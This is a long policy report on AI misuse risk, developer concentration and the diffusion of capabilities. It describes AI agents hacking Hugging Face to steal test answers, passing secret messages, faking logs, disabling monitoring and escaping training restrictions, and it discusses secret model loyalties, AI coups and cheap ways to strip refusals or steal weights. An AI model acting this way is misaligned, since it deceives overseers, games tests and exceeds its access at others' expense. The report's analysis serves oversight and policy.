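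It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the models of late 2026. The companies have since replaced every model used in the laboratory trial, some several times. Newer models may well make fewer of the errors with DNA sequences that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors since their trial. Better text may help less with manual skill. The finding of no significant uplift is therefore good evidence about beginners using AI in mid-2025 but weak evidence about anyone using it now. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, and these trials should provide more evidence.

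The trials also leave out people who may gain more than beginners. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that somebody with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong's participants had four hours of general training in using AI, whereas Boko Haram's commanders had repeated instruction from specialists and a unit that put questions to the AI for them. A trial of isolated beginners could therefore understate what an organised group can get from the same model.

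On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, and the participants didn't have to acquire dangerous materials or avoid the police. Real attackers would also face those obstacles, including any checks by the companies that sell DNA.

### The dispute over terrorism

Terrorism researchers disagree about how much any of this changes the threat. Sceptics point to the weapons terrorists have used. Most attackers choose weapons that are cheap, easy to get and likely to work, such as knives, vehicles and home-made bombs. When they innovate, they usually find a new use for an ordinary object. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA turned a pocket timer sold to motorists into a bomb component. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, worked on chemical and biological weapons for years without showing that it could use them on a serious scale.

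Politicians have also been wrong about terrorist threats. In 2003, Britain and the United States justified invading Iraq partly by the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. Politicians later warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but so far nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Preparing for the wrong danger diverts money and attention from preventing the attacks that do happen.

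*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes a position closer to the middle. It predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effects will add up gradually without transforming terrorism. It describes propaganda and recruitment as among the most important uses, because AI makes persuasive text, images and translations much cheaper to produce.

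Juelich's interviews count against the view that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda, but they fit the rest of the sceptical argument quite well. Boko Haram used chatbots because they were cheap and available, and it used them to fight a conventional war more effectively. Some former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but none described using AI for that purpose. If this pattern is typical, the people who test AI models may be concentrating on the wrong attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should hire specialists in conventional attacks and treat these attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

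The harder disagreement is over whether AI could make a mass-casualty weapon cheap and reliable enough for terrorists to prefer it. We can't tell from terrorists' past behaviour because, as with biologists, it may reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of desire. The laboratory trial suggests that most of the difficulty remained in mid-2025, at least for beginners working alone.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what would have caused it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

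Committing to predictions in advance is a strength in a field where people can easily explain any attack afterwards. But the nine predictions describe how an attack would happen, so a sceptic could accept them all and still think an attack very unlikely. If no attack occurs, the predictions can't be tested. Because Juelich worked on both the pre-mortem and the Boko Haram study, the two are also not fully independent evidence of a growing threat.

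### Estimating attacks that have not happened

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in the four years since there has been no major terrorist attack of the kind the pre-mortem describes. Like the ten quiet years in the example of a 5 per cent yearly risk, these four are weak evidence of safety. If such attacks happened at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in four years would be

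P(none) = e^(−4r)

If attacks happen on average once every 20 years, the chance of four years without one is 82 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent if they happen once every thousand years. An attack-free record therefore barely helps to distinguish the two rates, although one is 50 times the other. Even at one attack every two years, the chance of seeing none so far would be 14 per cent. These figures also assume a constant rate, but AI models have changed a great deal since 2022.

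In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past ones. They add that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of, and propose systematically generating and refining catastrophe scenarios before estimating their probability. This could widen the range of dangers analysts consider, but a vivid scenario is not evidence that the event is likely.

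Forecasts are the usual substitute for statistics, and the laboratory trial provided a rare check on their accuracy. Before the results were known, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated that 12 per cent of participants would finish the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners, with or without AI. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial found no such increase, but it was too small to rule out a doubling.

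Forecasters in the same project thought an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They may have expected the risk to rise less than the uplift because people other than beginners can also cause outbreaks, for example through laboratory accidents. If beginners accounted for a quarter of the risk and their part rose fivefold, the total would double, but the forecasters may have reasoned differently.

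The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Agreement helps a government somewhat in deciding how much to spend on protection, but the shared estimate could still be wrong, since no outbreak has tested it.

The evidence on the two kinds of diffuse misuse is very different. The evidence on fraud includes thousands of victims' complaints and detailed accounts of the gangs' methods, and the main uncertainty is how much worse AI has made fraud. The evidence on catastrophic attacks comes from trials of some of the skills an attack would take, interviews with terrorists who have used AI for other purposes, and forecasts.

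## What makes developer risk concentrated

Developer risk is concentrated because it comes from a few companies, which any government can find. But governments often don't know what is happening inside these companies, and sometimes the companies don't know either.

### How a developer can cause harm

A company can lose control of a model it is testing or using internally. The model can be dangerous even if no customer uses it, and people outside the company may not know it exists. The harm it can do depends on the systems it can access, which may include other firms' computers or the company's own code and monitoring systems.

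A flaw in a released model can also reach every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI's update to the model behind ChatGPT made it so flattering, even about users' bad ideas, that the company withdrew the update within days. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, a fault that harmed one in a million would harm 1,200 people.

Sharing one model also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. About ten hospitals will have a failure on a typical day, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model, the average number of failures is the same, but on most days there are none, and on about one day in 100 the system fails at every hospital.

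Theft of a model's weights is a third danger. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's logs or filters. A foreign state might keep the copy secret, so that only a few people had the capability. A criminal might instead publish it, and one company's failure would then lead to misuse by many people. Fining the developer would not recover the copy in either case.

Finally, executives or officials might use a developer's models to gain power they have no right to. Precautions against the other dangers may not help much here. Cutting a model off from the internet makes escape and theft harder, but it is little protection against an executive with the authority to reconnect it.

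### Development, services and control

*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates concentration of development (how few organisations build the best models), services (how few companies run them for customers) and control (how few people decide what they do). One kind can occur without another. For example, one developer could license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, or two hosting companies could serve a billion people who all choose their own tasks. The essay concludes that development is clearly becoming concentrated, services are probably consolidating, and control remains fairly widely spread.

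A shared flaw mostly requires concentrated development, because customers get the same flaw even if 100 companies host the model. Adding hosts may make the model's weights easier to steal, since each host that holds a copy is another possible target. A seizure of power requires concentrated control.

The essay also argues that as long as many users direct AI towards different ends, the world's AI systems are unlikely to all unite behind a single harmful goal. This is reasonable for released models, though users only choose the tasks, and the developer can change the model or close their accounts. An unreleased model has no outside users, so everything it does depends on the developer's staff and how well they can control it.

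### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test called ExploitGym (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The test measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack, and it contains 898 problems based on real vulnerabilities.

They entered through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data, then gained wider privileges and moved through its internal systems. Axios reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI said its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

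Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For those five days, the public knew as little about who was behind the attack as it usually knows about who is behind a scam, even though the source was one of the best-known companies in the world.

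In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the report found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Separate agents pursuing the same test had become more like a group, so it is risky to assume that a company's many copies of a model will fail independently.

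OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running research tasks that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then restored these tasks one at a time, under stricter isolation. Before the attack, its monitoring focused on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires that all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations involving tool use be monitored. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

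An hour would be a great improvement on an attack that lasted two and a half days. But the hour starts only when the monitoring system detects a problem, and OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, about 20 per cent as much as the model activity it covers.

Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, seeking to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 alleged escapes as one violation,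 each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer the company had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than either penalty.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, so the attack did not reflect a problem unique to OpenAI. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

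### The September pause

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. An agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 20 September, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with tools. It had also disclosed other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, some by accessing government websites without permission.

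On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from persistence, but persistence can also lead it to keep looking for a way around a barrier.

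The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when it had done enough to resume. A company at the frontier also loses fairly little by pausing for 11 days. If OpenAI paused for six months while Anthropic and Google carried on, it could lose its position, so the decision to pause would be much harder when the problem was most serious.

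### Why known companies are hard to regulate

A regulator can't observe an AI model on a company's own machines the way an environmental inspector can measure a factory's smoke from outside the fence, so it depends largely on what the company chooses or is forced to hand over. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and the court has yet to decide the case.

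Outside experts need the company's permission too. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does little to show whether the company was negligent, which a court would most want to know.

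Even a company that cooperates fully can't give an inspector information it never collected. By California's account, OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Faked logs make this worse, because the records an inspector would ask for may be wrong.

Developers can also influence the rules, which scammers mostly cannot. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the law he signed a year later, required neither outside audits nor a shutdown mechanism. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports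 that SB 53 too became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. The company may have changed its mind. It also has a commercial reason to want common rules, since a firm that spends heavily on monitoring is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to do the same. Lawmakers need developers' technical advice either way. A company with an interest in a bill can still be right about it, but few people outside the industry know enough to judge whether it is.

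Some developers also supply the governments that are supposed to regulate them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that relies on a company's models for intelligence or military planning will hesitate to order the company to switch them off.

### Use inside the company

Many product rules apply when a company sells something, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but at a hearing on 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The requirement covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and the attack had started as a test. State Senator Scott Wiener,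 who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

SB 53, in the text published by the law firm Sidley, does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries should show officials what a company is worried about. They are less likely to reveal a danger the company has missed or played down, because the company does the assessing.

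Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will have strong reasons to use their best models internally before selling them, above all to speed up AI research. If those models build better models, which then do more of the research, a company's abilities could grow very quickly without outsiders knowing. Staff could lose control of models that have access to the company's code and computing power. The company, or a few people in it, could also acquire great power without anyone outside noticing.

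Apollo points out that governments already regulate other dangerous things before anyone sells them. A laboratory that keeps a deadly virus must follow safety rules even if it never sells a product. For AI, Apollo recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict which staff may use a model and for what, and share some information with the government. In October 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, similarly called for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*).

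A reasonable objection is that much internal use is research, including the tests that make released models safer. If a company needed permission for each experiment, it might run fewer safety tests, or discover a dangerous ability only after customers did.

But a rule can treat experiments differently according to their risk. A small model with no access to tools is far less dangerous than a thousand capable agents that can run code. OpenAI already draws this distinction, applying its strictest security to its Astra models and to work involving cyberattacks. That leaves the question of who checks that a company follows its own rules. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations, including Apollo, begin embedded assessments on terms agreed with the company.

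### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The harms discussed so far are mostly ones the developer did not want. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider harm that a developer intends. They argue that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

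The argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people's help. It depends on soldiers following orders and officials continuing to work, and some may refuse. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

The next premise is that advanced AI could replace these people. An army of autonomous weapons and a government run by AI would not need willing soldiers or officials. A sudden robot coup is unlikely, because today's armies are made up of people, and buying enough robots to replace them would take years and be hard to hide. But if armies automate gradually for ordinary military reasons, the soldiers who might have refused to take part could be gone before anyone plans a coup.

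The AI would also have to obey the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could come about:

- A head of state or military leader could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to that leader alone.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that a model passed its tests and served its buyers normally until the moment came to help with a coup.
- A few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

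The authors argue that a secret loyalty in a frontier model will become easier to hide as AI does more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about it. Hundreds of people work on such a model now. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could make the company much safer from outside attackers, but if the models doing the checking had the same secret loyalty, they might not report it.

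Another premise is that very few organisations will have such AI, and that the leader may use it to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. The leading American companies are currently close competitors, so anyone who tried to seize power with one company's models would face opponents with nearly equal ones. This is a strong objection to the third route, though it could weaken if automated research let one company get far ahead. It matters little for the first route, because a president who controls the army doesn't need better AI than every other laboratory.

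The argument also assumes that courts, legislatures and the public would fail to stop the attempt in time. These checks depend partly on people who can refuse to cooperate, so they weaken if AI takes over those people's jobs. A country could, however, keep human officers in command of its weapons, or buy AI from several suppliers so that no single loyalty controlled all its systems. The paper recommends using several suppliers, along with rules against using AI to seize power and audits for secret loyalties.

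Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case depends on how plausible the premises are together. If each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. These figures are the chance that a coup of this kind becomes possible, and somebody would still have to attempt it. Even the lower figure would justify some modest precautions, because a ruler who no longer needed human supporters might be hard to remove.

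### Does it matter who is in charge?

In a coup with AI soldiers, a human might give the orders, or the AI might be pursuing its own aims. AI researchers usually treat these as separate problems, misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction. When models act as agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful, and what it then does may look much the same as if it had started by itself.

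Many of the technical defences also overlap. Monitoring can catch harmful users and harmful models. A search for models that abruptly change their behaviour could find one that had been hiding its aims or one that somebody had given a secret loyalty. Ngo therefore groups humans and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately into "misaligned coalitions", and suggests that their size usually matters more than who leads them. People who fear small coalitions have reason to worry about spreading AI widely, and those who fear large ones have reason to worry about concentrating it.

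Ngo's main example is biological weapons. He points out that states have probably built most of the worst ones. People often imagine terrorists making them with an openly available model, which would be a reason to keep such models closed. But closing models would not stop a state that has its own AI, and it could deprive defenders of useful tools.

Two historical cases support the view that an actor's size matters. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain and killed nobody.

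The conclusion about open models is less secure because it assumes that the state can build a good model itself, which is true of the United States and China but not of most countries. A poorer government with a weapons programme might depend on a published model as much as a terrorist would. The conclusion also assumes that openness helps defenders more than it helps every small group that gains access at the same time. The merits of this policy therefore depend on whether the attacker could get an equally good model elsewhere, and the attacker's size is only a rough guide to that.

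The example also can't show that it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI is in charge, because humans are in charge of both the state and the terrorists. A fairer test would keep the size of the actor the same and change only who is in charge. Suppose an OpenAI executive had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defences and its first steps in stopping the intrusion would have been much the same, as Ngo predicts. Afterwards, though, prosecutors could have charged the executive, and the fear of prison might deter the next one. The threat of prison wouldn't deter the agents, but OpenAI can retrain or isolate them. An executive could also have ordered staff to switch off the monitoring, so the company's own isolation and monitoring would have offered much less protection.

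## How capabilities spread from a few developers to many users

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that only a handful of companies could have built in July 2026. Within a few years, many more organisations will probably be able to build or run equally capable models. The same danger can then come from anyone with a good computer, and rules written for the original few companies will no longer cover it.

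### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two aims of AI policy. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is approaching human abilities can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The novice remains just as dangerous after better models appear, so the government has to keep watching everyone who can obtain that ability, a group that grows over time.

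Suppose five companies can afford to build such a model today, and the number triples every year as the cost falls. After five years there will be 1,215, but a rule for the frontier would still cover about five companies. As N triples each year in the formula for the chance that at least one actor causes a catastrophe, the authorities would have to cut the average p by two-thirds every year to keep the risk constant.

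Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can restrict them because a bomb still takes a large amount of enriched uranium. If that amount kept shrinking, inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

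Toner directs the argument at Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that each of these measures may have a place. For example, export controls can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many countries build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner objects to relying on such measures indefinitely to prevent misuse, and would use modest delays to gain time for protective measures, a period Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

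Toner explicitly exempts the danger of AI taking control from this argument, and a new kind of loss of control is indeed most likely to appear first in the most capable models. But a risk that only a few developers pose today can later come from many, because the ability to escape from a test environment is also a fixed capability. If a model as capable as the one that escaped in July became cheap to train, thousands of organisations could make OpenAI's mistake, and most of them would have far less money for monitoring.

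### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. Their model has two steps. Money buys computing operations, and training turns those operations into performance. If i is the investment, h the number of operations a given sum buys, and a the performance that a given number of operations produces, then

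performance = a(h(i))

Better chips improve h and better training methods improve a. With either improvement, the same money buys more performance than it did a year earlier, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A given level of performance also costs less, so more people can afford it, which they call the access effect.

A simplified version shows how the two fit together. Suppose performance depends only on the money spent multiplied by an efficiency that triples every year. If one company spends R times as much as another, the smaller company will match the larger one's present performance after

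T = ln R / ln 3 years

A company with a tenth of the leading company's money takes 2.1 years to match its capabilities, and one with a thousandth takes 6.3 years. If every company's spending stays constant, these gaps stay the same, because the leader keeps improving too. They widen if the leader raises its spending faster than the others, as the largest developers historically have. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010.

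The leading developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, so governments have good reason to make them test for it and share what they find. But the model describes performance on a measurable score, such as how well a program predicts text. Practical abilities are harder to predict and can appear abruptly as that score rises, so a leader may not realise which ability it has just made available to its followers.

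A developer's lead also matters less when there is a ceiling on how well a task can usefully be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better program is of little use. Some harmful tasks may also have ceilings. Once a model can write a convincing scam message in any language, a scammer gains little from a better model, and it no longer matters to the victim if the most advanced models are years ahead.

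### How quickly the cost falls

If the cost of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $33 million next year and about $410,000 in five years. A university department or a successful gang of scammers could afford that, whereas $100 million would strain most companies.

In the cases Pilz and colleagues describe, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly three each year. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, a yearly fall by a factor of about 3.2.

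Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better training methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Pilz and colleagues estimated that better hardware doubles the computing available per dollar about every two years. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of about four each year. Given the uncertainty in the training-methods estimate alone, that factor could be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.5.

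| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | $38 million | $5.7 million | $840,000 |
| 3 times | $33 million | $3.7 million | $410,000 |
| 4 times | $25 million | $1.6 million | $98,000 |
| 7.5 times | $13 million | $240,000 | $4,200 |

Over five years, the uncertainty about the rate makes estimates differ by a factor of 200. The average rate would do little to help a government predict when a gang could afford a particular ability.

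The rate may also differ between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements separately and found that much of the gain came from methods that help more as the training run gets bigger. People training small models had gained far less than the average suggested. If this holds for newer methods, the access effect is slower for somebody with $10,000 than the table implies. A large training run also takes skilled engineers, so computing is only part of the cost.

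Most misusers will run an existing model rather than train one, and the price of running one has fallen faster. The research group Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of using a model with a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were recent and may not have lasted. But even if the price fell only ninefold each year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1.40 in three years.

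### Open release, distillation and theft

Users don't have to pay for training if someone else does and publishes the model. The time T in the simple model is therefore a poor estimate of when most people gain a capability. A person with a thousandth of a leading company's budget might wait six years to afford to train an equally capable model, but only months for a rich company to release one.

Distillation lowers the cost of catching up for a developer that is behind. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the effect on its own models in January 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its large reasoning model R1. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a difficult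 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained extensively by trial and reward, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent.

How much a smaller model gains from distillation depends on what it already knows. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the models highly, but more careful tests showed that they had copied ChatGPT's confident style and gained little knowledge outside the topics in the training examples. DeepSeek's smaller models did better partly because mathematics has checkable answers and the examples included the reasoning. A rival can probably copy a way of working through problems more easily than a large body of facts.

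A company that sells access to its model can forbid distillation, which means training another model on its model's outputs, but the questions used for this look much like a busy customer's. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures don't show how much the exchanges improved their models. If the figures are right, each account held fewer than 700 exchanges on average, so the average account would not have stood out much.

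A thief who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta had intended to share the model widely, so it guarded the weights less closely than a company guards its most valuable secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. According to the report, stopping the most capable states would take security measures that don't yet exist.

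The size of a model's file offers one defence against theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up roughly a terabyte at one byte per weight. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, but would need three months at one megabit a second. A company can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, as Anthropic has done since 2025. This limit doesn't stop an employee from taking the weights out on a disk, and it protects small models less because they are quicker to copy.

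### Cheaper hardware and decentralised training

A downloaded model is useful only to people whose computers can run it. Toner writes that an ability that first needs one of the world's best clusters can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI measured a shorter gap in August 2025. The best models that fit on one high-end gaming card, which cost about $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Much of this progress comes from better small models, many of them made by distillation, so chip controls alone would have only partly slowed it.

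Small models, however, may do better on published tests than on unfamiliar work, because their developers can train them for the tests. An agent that works for a day without help also needs more memory and processing than one that answers a question. The delay is probably greater for long, difficult tasks.

Decentralised training could weaken another control. Developers normally train a frontier model in one place, on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and a cloud provider or a government can find a building of that size. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In an experiment with eight groups, this reduced communication 500-fold without making the model worse. At that level of communication, ordinary internet connections are fast enough to link computers on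 different continents.

In November 2024 Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 groups of chips across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each piece of text. GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished two years earlier, probably took about 350 times as many. The participants used specialised data-centre chips rather than home computers. Decentralised training therefore doesn't yet threaten rules for frontier models, because anyone who can assemble enough chips to train one can be found through the companies that sold the chips. But it does threaten rules meant to control a fixed level of capability, since the number of chips needed to reach that level falls every year.

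### How far open-weight models are behind

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the date and the test. In November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight language models reached a given score 5 to 22 months after the best closed ones, depending on the test, with a typical lag of about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two figures are hard to compare because the method changed, but Chinese developers also released several strong models between the two estimates, which may have shortened the lag.

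The average gap between models can hide a larger gap in the abilities that matter most for misuse. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the widest gaps in software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more problems than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but its finding is plausible because long tasks with many steps reveal weaknesses that short questions miss.

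These measurements are at least a year old, and every model in them has since been replaced. In late 2026, the gap is still a matter of months. Measurements of public models also leave out models that the leading companies use only internally. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after its release, the world has had nine months to prepare, but outsiders have known about only the last three.

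### After the weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer log requests, close accounts or correct a flaw in copies that people already have. The safeguards inside the model remain, but they are cheap to remove. Lermen and colleagues (2023) took a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Using one processor and less than $200, they retrained it until it refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests. The model kept its general abilities.

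Later work made refusals even easier to remove. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open models and found that each one's tendency to refuse depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. They identified the pattern by comparing each model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. Deleting it stopped the refusals without retraining or examples of harmful answers. People now routinely publish copies of open models with the refusals already removed, so users don't need to know how to remove them.

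A published model can also become more dangerous after release. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique will suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. A provider could respond by withdrawing a hosted model, but anyone with a downloaded copy could still use the technique once they learned it. Tests before release can only measure what people know how to do with the model at the time.

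### Safeguards for open-weight models

A developer can test an open-weight model more realistically by retraining it as a well-funded attacker might than by asking the finished model harmful questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, but it was slightly better at biology than other open models.

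This is the right kind of test because it measures the model an attacker could make. But few developers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power, and a small company could easily conclude that its model was safe only because its staff were poor at making it dangerous. A bad result also leaves the developer with an awkward decision, since it has already paid for the training.

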